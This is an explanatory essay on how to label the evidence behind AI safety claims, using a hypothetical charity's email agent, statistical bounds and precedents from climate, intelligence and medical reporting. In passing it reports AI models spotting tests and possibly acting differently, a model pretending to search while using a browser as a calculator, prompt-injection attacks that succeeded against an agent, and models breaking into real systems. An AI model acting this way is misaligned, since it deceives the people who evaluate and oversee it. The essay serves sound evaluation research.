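# Labeling the epistemic strength of each claim in AI safety arguments

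## Safety claims and the three kinds of evidence behind them

AI developers, and the researchers and regulators who check their work, make factual claims about what a system does. For example, they may claim that a chatbot rarely gives out dangerous instructions, or that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) cannot delete a database. Such a claim may rest on test results, on a search for flaws that found none, or on a mathematical proof, and readers often cannot tell which from the wording. Labeling a claim means attaching a short record of the kind and amount of evidence behind it, and of its scope, meaning the system version, safeguards, users, inputs and period to which it applies.

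### Where the claims appear

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965; carmakers and healthcare bodies use them too, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for advanced AI in which the developer writes the case and an outside evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, assesses it. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use stays below some threshold, for example 0.1%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into true-or-false claims,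 evidence such as test results, and the arguments that connect the two. Developers use the case to show that they designed and tested with the risks in mind, regulators use it to decide on approval, and auditors use it to hold the company to account from one version to the next.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the developer's tests and their results. It is a form of evaluation report and need not argue for any overall conclusion. People outside the company depend on it heavily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the public learns the results of third-party audits mostly through system cards and related publications, often with little detail about the auditors' methods. Because readers also want different things, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, has separate presentations for developers, auditors and policymakers.

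Interpretability papers examine the computation inside a model, for instance to test whether an internal signal tracks the model's recognition that a statement is false. Their first readers are other researchers. But Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one type that a safety case can use, so a claim about a model's internals may end up supporting a decision to release the model.

### A flaw exists, occurs at some rate, or never occurs

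A claim about a flaw can take three forms. The first is that the flaw exists, such as "some input makes the model reveal a password." The second is about how often the flaw occurs, such as "the model reveals a password in fewer than one conversation in 100,000." The third is that the flaw does not exist, such as "no input makes the model reveal a password."

One failure that other people can reproduce proves that a flaw exists and refutes the claim that it never occurs. Tests that find no failure cannot prove that the flaw is absent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the philosopher's general point about existence claims, which is that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there is none elsewhere. By the same reasoning, seeing any number of white swans does not verify that all swans are white.

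Programmers know the asymmetry from *Notes on Structured Programming*, where Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed it to be right about whichever ones came up.

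The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the rule. If the set of possible inputs is finite and small enough, a tester can try every one, and the tests then amount to a proof. Language models accept far too many inputs for this. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces accepts about 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts that are only ten pieces long.

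Repeated tests are better suited to claims about a rate. A single failure shows only that the rate is above zero, while a long run of tests can narrow down its value. A rate has no definite meaning without a description of the kind of cases it covers.

### Sampling evidence, failed searches and constructive guarantees

Sampling evidence consists of results on test cases drawn from some distribution, such as last month's user requests. It supports an estimate of a rate, or an upper bound on one. Drug trials are a familiar example. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. Surveillance after licensing linked the vaccine to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, at a rate of about one extra case per 10,000 recipients. The maker withdrew it in October 1999. In *Evaluating the safety of a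 rotavirus vaccine*, Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) write that clinical studies before licensing had observed no association. A later review, *Rotavirus Vaccines*, reports that those trials hinted at the harm but were too small to demonstrate it. For the next vaccine, Merck enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, chiefly to look for this one illness. The planners expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, so the trial's final criterion required the data to rule out only a more than tenfold increase in risk. Heyse and colleagues note that a single study "can never prove the absence of risk".

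Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied the same method to OpenAI's chatbots. They took real, anonymized conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior, and the researchers used the share of bad replies in each category to forecast its rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but one was far too low. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. The method can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of containing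 no instance of it.

A failed search is one that deliberately looked for a flaw and found none. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely it was to find a flaw if one existed, and that probability can be hard to know. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated that the ships had a 0.77 probability of detecting the beacons if they passed within range, after allowing for the limits of the sensors and the chance that the crash had destroyed the beacons. They therefore multiplied the probability of each location the ships had covered by 0.23, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. The wreck was found in 2011 inside the covered area. Investigators connected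 the one beacon they recovered to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. Both beacons were probably dead, in which case the ships had no chance of hearing them.

In AI, the searching is usually done by a red team, a group of specialists who play the attacker. Their work supports what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which claims that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The red team lists the strategies by which the system or its users might do harm, then designs stand-in tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to master. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after training on them. The argument works only if the red team is roughly as good at thinking up strategies as the people who will later use the system. Clymer and colleagues concede that developers could find this hard to justify.

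A constructive guarantee is a proof or built-in limit showing that a stated property holds in every case within stated assumptions. Dijkstra gave a small example for two lines of program that work on the numbers *r* and *dd*. The first line halves *dd*. The second subtracts *dd* from *r* if *dd* is no greater than *r*. Suppose *r* starts at least 0 and less than *dd*. After the halving, *r* is less than twice *dd*. If *r* is now at least *dd*, the subtraction makes it at least 0 and less than *dd*. Otherwise, *r* is already less than *dd* and doesn't change. So *r* always ends at least 0 and less than *dd*, even for numbers nobody will ever try. The proof assumes exact halving. On a machine that rounds down to whole numbers, starting with *dd* = 5 and *r* = 4 leaves both equal to 2, so the property fails.

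*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a similar result about software that runs AI agents. It addresses prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction hidden in material it was only supposed to read. The paper presents a small programming language in which every piece of data carries a tag for its origin and secrecy. A computer-checked theorem establishes, roughly, that in any program in the language, even one the model writes for itself, untrusted data can affect trusted results only by affecting whether the program finishes. The result again rests on explicit assumptions, here that developers tag the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive action. The protection does not apply where a program explicitly reclassifies untrusted data as trusted.

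### Four statements from 10,000 clean tests

A hypothetical charity uses an AI agent to read donor records and draft emails. The agent must not disclose confidential data, meaning anything in the records that an email's recipient has no right to see, such as another donor's address, bank details, or the name behind an anonymous gift. Before launch, the charity runs the agent on 10,000 test tasks, and a checker inspects every draft and flags no disclosures. The charity could then make four different statements in its report.

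"We saw no disclosure in 10,000 tests" is a statement about the past. It needs a complete record of the runs, including any that were excluded from the count. It is useful evidence only if the checker can recognize a disclosure, which the charity can test by planting some in sample drafts and counting how many the checker catches.

"The agent passed the disclosure suite" adds a verdict, so it needs a description of the suite and a pass mark that the charity fixed before it saw the results. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that AI evaluations are experiments and that readers should ask what the experimenters measured and which claims the measurement supports. She observes that naming the capital of Laos from memory and picking it from four options both test geography but provide different evidence. If the charity's suite consists of thank-you notes that each draw on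 a single record, a pass is poor evidence about how the agent would handle a mass mailing that draws on thousands.

The charity must assume far more before it can write "The agent will not disclose confidential data in deployment". It needs a linking assumption, which states what must be true for the test results to apply to real use. That assumption depends heavily on how the charity chose its tasks. If staff drew them at random from real requests, the results are sampling evidence. If a security firm wrote them to trick the agent, the same 10,000 clean results are a failed search, which is probably a more demanding test but does not show how often the agent would disclose data in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches on misbehaviors whose frequency changed by at least half between models. Replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of change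 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

The agent must also behave the same way in tests as it does at work. This is not safe to assume, because a model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each. When Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

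Even a perfectly representative sample can show that a failure is rare, but not that it will never happen. At 95% confidence, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a charity sending 50,000 emails a year should expect some 15 disclosures. More testing lowers this upper bound but never brings it to zero. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) accept that a developer may never observe every way a system can fail, however long testing continues, so they bound the probability that the next output contains a failure of a kind not yet seen. Some problems may appear only in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions agents' reliance on outdated information as a possible example.

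The claim "The agent cannot disclose confidential data" does not follow from the 10,000 tests, and it would not follow from 10 million. It needs a constructive guarantee. The charity might, for instance, install a filter that removes bank details from each record before the agent reads it. Tests could help confirm that the filter is running, but the claim would rest on the filter's design. The charity would also have to narrow the claim to the contents of the bank-details field, because the agent could still disclose an account number that a volunteer once typed into the notes.

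### Why a proof does not outrank a sample

These four statements grow steadily stronger, but ranking the evidence in the same order, with proof at the top, makes sense mainly when proof and testing concern the same property. A proof then covers inputs that no tester will reach. Brucker (2016) complains in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* that people often use Dijkstra's remark to support this ranking, presenting verification as the holy grail and testing as a necessary evil. Proof and testing usually concern different properties. The charity's filter guarantees one field, while a random sample of real tasks covers everything the agent does. If the agent put a stranger's address into one email in 500, a sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about 20 instances. The charity would learn more from that sample than from the guarantee. The guarantee would matter more if the charity's main worry were a thief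 who can try endless phrasings to get at the bank details.

Garby and colleagues proved theorems about their system and also tested it. In 1,296 runs under attack on a benchmark of banking tasks, the attack succeeded twice. Both times, the agent had been told to read a file and make the payment it specified, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program reclassified the contents as trusted, which the language allows. The theorem held in every run, but it did not guarantee that this kind of fraud would be prevented.

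Older branches of engineering expect several kinds of evidence at once. Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that amount to the developer having found no problems at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests such as bird strikes as one step among many. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacks the abilities needed for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. That argument relies almost entirely on tests of the model's behavior, and the reviewers found no explanation of why such tests are enough for so serious a claim. A safety case built only on proofs would need the same kind of explanation, since somebody still has to argue that the proven property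 is the one that keeps people safe.

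## What a label should say and how to choose it

A usable label needs seven fields: the form of the claim, the kind of evidence, its extent, the scope, the linking assumption, the author's confidence, and the result that would overturn the claim. The table fills them in for the charity's agent, assuming staff drew the 10,000 test tasks at random from real requests. The last column gives a mistake that can follow if an author omits the field.

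| Field | Entry for the charity's agent | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Form of claim | Rate: the agent discloses confidential data in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 drafts | Readers take a low rate to mean "never" |
| Kind of evidence | Sampling | Readers think that attackers tried to trick the agent and failed |
| Extent | 10,000 tasks with no disclosures flagged; 95% upper bound | A clean result on 50 tasks looks as good as one on 10,000 |
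| Scope | Launch version; requests from the charity's own staff | The charity changes the model and goes on quoting the old result |
| Linking assumption | Future requests resemble the sampled ones, and the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work | Readers take a test result for a forecast |
| Confidence | Moderate, because the sample contains few mass mailings | Readers take the 95% for the chance that the claim is true |
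| What would overturn it | Two or more disclosures in the first 1,000 drafts after launch | The charity keeps the claim despite evidence against it |

The figure in the last row follows from the claimed rate. An agent that disclosed data in 3 of every 10,000 drafts would produce two or more disclosures in 1,000 drafts less than 4% of the time, so that result would give the charity good reason to withdraw its claim.

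How to describe extent depends on the kind of evidence. For a sample, the author should give the number of cases and failures. For a search, the author should give the searchers' hours, tools and access to the system, and the share of planted flaws they found. For a guarantee, the author should state exactly what the theorem or limit covers and who or what checked it.

Labels belong on claims of fact, and "acceptably safe" is only partly factual. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) separate the factual question of whether a system meets a threshold from the value judgment that the threshold is strict enough. Tests can show that the agent probably discloses data in fewer than 3 of 10,000 drafts, but the charity's trustees have to decide whether that rate is tolerable.

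Authors easily forget to state the linking assumption because it seems obvious to them. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence analysts, requires them to state an assumption whenever an argument depends on it or it fills an important gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. For the charity, if next year's requests are mostly mass mailings, the true rate might be slightly above 3 in 10,000 or a hundred times higher, and there would be no way to tell from the tests.

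### Four questions that settle the kind of evidence

For a claim that a flaw is rare or absent, an author can find the kind of evidence by asking four questions in order.

*How did the testers choose their cases?* The results are sampling evidence if the testers drew cases at random from a population they can describe, and search evidence if they picked cases to cause trouble. Many test suites are neither, because somebody wrote down whatever examples came to mind. An author should treat such a suite as a weak search, since a rate calculated from it wouldn't apply to any defined population.

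*Would the procedure have found the flaw?* The best way to find out is to test it on a positive control, a case with a known flaw. If a search finds nine out of ten planted flaws and nothing else, that is good evidence against other flaws. If nobody has run such a test, the author should write "chance of detection unknown". Detection also matters for samples, because a checker that misses half of all disclosures makes the agent look twice as safe as it is.

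Evidence is a constructive guarantee if the argument covers every case, as a proof, a built-in limit or a complete check of all possible inputs does. A long run of successes is not a constructive guarantee, even if the author writes "in all cases" and means all the cases tested.

*Under what assumptions?* All evidence depends on assumptions, but in a constructive guarantee most of the risk is that one of them is false. The author should list them and ask the same questions about each one. For example, the charity's filter protects bank details only if every record passes through it. Staff might support that assumption by reading the code or by checking a random sample of records in the agent's log. If they used the sample, the constructive guarantee would depend on a sampled premise.

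### Hard cases and a fourth label

For some claims, none of the four questions has an answer. These claims need a fourth label, "judgment", which means that somebody reached the conclusion by reasoning from indirect or incomplete evidence. The label should name the person or group and give their reasons. A judgment may be well founded, and is sometimes the best available, but readers should know that no sample, search or proof supports the claim directly.

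A fixed set of adversarial prompts, such as 500 known tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, is a search because people chose the prompts to cause failures, so it does not need the fourth label. If none works, the search has failed. If ten work, the flaw exists, and "98% safe" describes the list but is weak evidence of how safe the chatbot is for its users. Such a search also becomes less informative with age, since developers may train their models on published prompts while attackers invent new ones. The results count as sampling evidence only if the testers drew the 500 prompts at random from a larger collection, and even then they are evidence only about the share of that collection that works.

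Saying that a certificate holds with 99.9% probability can mean either that the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong or that the property holds for 99.9% of inputs. One method for image classifiers produces certificates of the first kind. It adds random noise to a picture thousands of times, counts the classifier's answers, and uses the counts to prove that no sufficiently small change to the picture can alter the most common answer. The proof covers every such change, but it relies on an estimate from random samples, so up to one certificate in a thousand could be wrong. These certificates should be labeled constructive guarantees with a sampled premise. The second meaning is a claim about a rate, and it gives little assurance against an attacker who can search for the remaining 0.1%.

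Exhaustive enumeration is a constructive guarantee if the list of cases is complete. Suppose the charity restricts the agent to 40 standard letters and 12 groups of donors. Staff can then check all 480 combinations. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so one clean run of each combination does not show that the next run will be clean. The charity would have to make the output the same every time or have ordinary software assemble the letters.

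An expert's estimate is a judgment, no matter how eminent the expert is. Lee and colleagues accept expert assessment as evidence when test data are incomplete, and ask for diverse expertise, open reasoning and explicitly recorded uncertainty. If the expert's past forecasts have been scored, the author should cite that record as sampling evidence about the expert to support the estimate.

Extrapolation from earlier models mixes two kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues give the example of a company that infers the safety of an updated model from its benchmark scores and from more than a year of safe use of its two predecessors. The record of use is sampling evidence about the predecessors. Applying it to the new model requires a linking assumption, which is a judgment unless somebody has measured how well such extrapolations have worked before. Williams and colleagues made that kind of measurement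 when they compared their forecasts for unreleased OpenAI models with what happened after release.

The remaining case is a model's report about itself. If the charity asks the agent whether it has ever disclosed confidential data and the agent says no, the value of that answer depends on whether anyone has tested such answers. Staff could induce some disclosures, ask the agent about each, and count how many it admits. If it admits nine out of ten, its denials can be treated as searches with a known chance of detection, assuming it is equally candid about disclosures that staff did not induce. Without such a test, relying on the denial is a judgment, and probably a poor one.

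### Precedents in climate science, intelligence and medicine

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps confidence and likelihood on separate scales. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use these ratings to guide their choice among five confidence levels. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means 90–100% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. Authors must not treat a confidence level as a probability, or write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings and assign no confidence level. They must also give a "traceable account" of how they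 evaluated the evidence for each finding.

ODNI's likelihood scale has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University, gives an invented example in which analysts judge that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow, but have low confidence in that judgment. The paper calls this combination nonsensical, because analysts who trust their evidence so little should not be almost certain.

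Medicine has a scheme called GRADE for rating the evidence about treatments. Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical research, uses it to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Core GRADE 4*, evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomized studies starts at low. Reviewers then adjust the rating. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons for lowering it:

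- risk of bias in the studies
- imprecision
- inconsistency between results
- indirectness, as when the patients studied differ from those whom doctors will treat
- publication bias, meaning that disappointing results stay unpublished

Three less common reasons can raise the rating: a very large effect, a response that grows with the dose, and any remaining bias probably making the effect look smaller than it is. The rating also determines the wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, describes the convention, in which a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably" reduces it if moderate, and "may" reduce it if low.

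The GRADE reasons apply to AI almost unchanged. A faulty checker creates a risk of bias, a small sample gives an imprecise rate, and test tasks unlike real ones are indirect evidence. A developer who drops unfavorable runs from the count creates a form of publication bias. An author who writes "moderate" in the confidence field should name one of these reasons or a similar one. GRADE's starting levels fit AI less well. GRADE can rank study designs because they all address the same question, whether a treatment works, but proofs and samples about an AI system seldom address the same question as each other.

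A different drawback of the climate and intelligence scales is that their lowest bands are too wide for AI. Failure rates of 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 10 million would both be "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but a chatbot with a million conversations a day would fail 300 times a day at the first rate and about twice a week at the second. ODNI's scale does not go below 1%. Labels for claims about rare failures therefore need to include a number.

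### How readers interpret "very unlikely"

A number is also safer because readers interpret probability words differently than authors intend. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey that Budescu and his colleagues ran in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability the authors meant. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. One sentence described more frequent heat waves as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%. Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, reports that the vast majority of participants understood it as about 70%.

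Some readers could consult the IPCC's translation table, while others saw the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Printing the numbers in the sentence brought readers' estimates closer to the official ranges and made those estimates vary less. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of readers who understood the phrase as intended.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested more formats with ODNI's scale. In the study, 924 people, mostly Australians, read statements from US intelligence reports in one of four randomly assigned versions: words alone, words with a link to the official table, words with a pop-up showing the range, or words with the range in brackets. Each participant gave the lowest and highest probability that the report's writers might have meant. The average overlap between this range and the official one was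 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with the numbers in brackets. Fewer than half of those given the link clicked it.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) pointed out in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that the scoring was harsh. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, even though that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. When they rescored the data without this penalty, the overlap rose to 51% for words alone, 60% with either the link or the pop-up, and 82% with numbers in brackets. A glossary at the back of a system card would therefore help only a little, and a number beside the word would help far more.

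These experiments covered fairly ordinary probabilities, but safety claims often concern much smaller ones, where readers' interpretations may differ more from what the author meant. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a risk of 10% on average. If the charity called its bound of 3 in 10,000 "rare", a typical reader might overestimate the risk more than 300-fold. Organizations also define the same word differently. "Likely" means 55–80% to ODNI and 66–100% to the IPCC, while *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives NATO's range as 60–90%. Readers may apply any of these meanings to the verbal grades in Anthropic's risk reports.

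### The nearest scheme for AI

No AI standard appears to require the kind of labels described here, though this is a judgment and not the result of a systematic search. Lee and colleagues write that the field lacks even a standard set of categories, so two organizations may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim". Their template framework is the closest published scheme to these labels.

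They divide claims into three types. An assertion-based claim states that a system is safe, or at least as safe as some other system. A constrained claim states that it is safe within set limits, such as text-only input from authorized employees. A capability-limited claim states that it is safe because it cannot do something, either because outside controls prevent it or because of the model's own properties. They sort evidence into seven families:

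- empirical tests and user studies
- comparisons with people or other systems
- mathematical models of risk
- expert assessment
- formal verification
- data from real use
- analysis of the model's internal mechanisms

The framework is based on a review of 112 studies, most of them on AI safety cases, in which Lee and colleagues found three recurring weaknesses. Claims that a system was "no worse than" another often came without a threshold or any account of how safe the other system was. Many safety cases left out how independent, complete or recent their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release. Anyone who uses the templates must therefore declare the comparison or threshold, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the events that require a fresh assessment. These requirements largely overlap with the fields for extent, scope and what would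 overturn the claim.

The evidence families are less helpful for judging strength because they describe where the evidence came from, not what it can support. Ordinary tests and red-team attacks both count as "empirical", so a reader cannot tell whether a 1% failure rate was estimated for normal use or measured against expert attackers. Lee and colleagues also classify the argument that a model is inherently incapable of serious harm as deductive, though one of their examples relies on the model refusing forbidden instructions "across tested scenarios". Under the four questions above, this would be a sample or a failed search, since nobody has shown that the refusals extend to untested scenarios.

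In Lee and colleagues' case study, a government pilot replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of one human and one AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse and that the government can safely adopt it. If the percentages are shares of bids, the difference is less than one bid in 200, which could easily be chance. A label would record a comparison of rates, based on a sample of 200, with the linking assumption that synthetic bids resemble real ones. It would also restrict the claim to consistency, because two reviewers who agree can both be wrong. The figures therefore do not support the wider claim that the process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as before.

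### False precision and box-ticking

The record of confidence levels in US intelligence should worry anyone who proposes labels. According to NIU, a 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria for each. Analysts seem to have used "moderate" for most reports, and senior readers were confused. Some critics said the levels gave a false sense of precision. Revised rules in 2015 did not end the confusion.

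Most fields of a label are less exposed to this problem because they record facts. A reviewer can find out how many tasks the charity ran and who chose them. The confidence field is the most exposed, so authors should give a reason whenever they fill it in. When the evidence is too thin for any grade, it is better to say so than to write "moderate". IPCC authors also have this option.

It is fair to call a bound of 0.02996% falsely precise, but rounding it to 3 in 10,000 solves most of the problem. Leaving the number out would not make readers more cautious, because they would supply their own. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts added scores such as "1/10" to their probability words. The analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements. The trial was not a controlled experiment, but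 its author, who worked in the unit, reports that the analysts got used to the numbers and that the practice drew more attention to their estimates.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Kaas and Habli write that older safety regulation required companies to meet detailed technical standards, which led them to focus on compliance and neglect understanding their risks. Regulators turned to safety cases partly for this reason. Labels could also become a compliance exercise, as could the reporting checklists that researchers have proposed for AI evaluations.

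Labeling fewer claims would help. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, and a safety report could likewise label only the claims that are open to doubt and that its conclusion depends on. Reviewers could then pick a few labels at random and ask for the records behind them. They might start with the linking assumptions, because an author who has pasted the same sentence under 30 claims has probably not thought about any of them.

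## Claims that rest on sampling

The charity's claim that its agent discloses confidential data in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 drafts comes from a one-line calculation. The result holds for future tasks only if the tests were independent, the checker caught every disclosure, and the test tasks resembled the future ones.

### The bound when no test fails

Let *p* be the true share of drafts in which the agent discloses confidential data. The chance that one draft is clean is 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, so that one result makes no other result more or less likely, the chance that all *n* drafts are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

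*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is just under 0.03%, or about 300 disclosures in a million conversations. The bound is close to 3/*n* whenever *n* is more than about 50, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If many testers calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate. The probability that this particular agent's leak rate is below 0.03% also depends on what the charity knew beforehand. If the agent had leaked an address the week before the tests, the trustees should be less than 95% sure.

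The rule also helps in planning tests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI's models answer about 100,000 conversations from a public collection. They note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that sample. A charity that wants to claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000 tests with no failures.

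### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of failures *k*. Its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would occur 2.5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, the upper limit is BETA.INV(0.975, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*) and the lower limit is BETA.INV(0.025, *k*, *n* − *k* + 1). With no failures, the lower limit is zero. An author who needs only an upper bound can replace 0.975 with 0.95, which for *k* = 0 gives the formula above.

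| Disclosures in 10,000 tests | One-sided 95% upper bound, per 10,000 | Two-sided 95% interval, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

A single disclosure raises the upper bound by more than half. If the charity then repaired the agent and reran the same 10,000 tasks with no disclosures, the bound would not return to 3 in 10,000, because staff would have changed the agent in response to those tasks. They would need to test the repaired agent on a fresh sample of tasks.

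### Shared templates, repeated runs and missed failures

Suppose staff had drawn only 400 real requests and written 25 variations of each. If the agent handles one version of a thank-you note safely, it will probably handle the other 24 safely too, so those 24 results add little information. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always identical. With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 10,000 tasks are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 to about 10 in 10,000. If *ρ* were 1, the tasks would be equivalent to only 400, and the bound would be about 75 in 10,000.

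Kaur (2026) cautions in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the design effect is a rough correction, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters. For the charity's 400 clusters, this model gives a bound of about 6 in 10,000, so the choice of method matters. A clean run also gives no estimate of *ρ*, because every result is the same. Staff would have to use a value from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or report the bound for a pessimistic value.

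Repeating each prompt creates clusters too. If the charity ran 2,000 tasks five times each, it would have 10,000 drafts, but only 2,000 independent results if the agent always treated a given task the same way. The bound would then be 15 in 10,000.

Kaur found this problem in the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in 2023. Four of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating this as 4 failures in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. However, the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. This rate is more relevant to deployment, because users receive answers. According to the card, about half of the answers to one of the four prompts were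 affected, which suggests a strong correlation within prompts.

The charity also has to correct the bound for disclosures that its checker misses. If the checker catches 80% of them, the bound on all disclosures is 0.03% divided by 0.8, or about 0.0375%. The 80% is also an estimate. If staff planted 50 disclosures and the checker caught 40, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its sensitivity runs from 66% to 90%, and at 66% the bound would be about 0.045%. The division also assumes that the planted disclosures resemble real ones. If the checker can't recognize a type of disclosure, such as a hint that identifies an anonymous donor, the bound doesn't cover that type.

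Detection is harder when nobody knows in advance what the failure looks like. When Williams and colleagues checked OpenAI's production traffic for new kinds of misbehavior, they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out with about 700,000 conversations was 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases. The rule of three would have given a figure almost seven times lower. Searches can also miss whole groups of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had broken into real systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the company later found a fourth incident.

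### How far a clean benchmark should change a reader's mind

A bound gives the range of rates that the data allow. Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift someone's belief, and measures this with a likelihood ratio. The calculation compares two possible harm rates: an elevated rate *p* and an acceptable rate *rp*. Kaur usually sets *r* to 0.5, because safety reports often claim to have halved a risk. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

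[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

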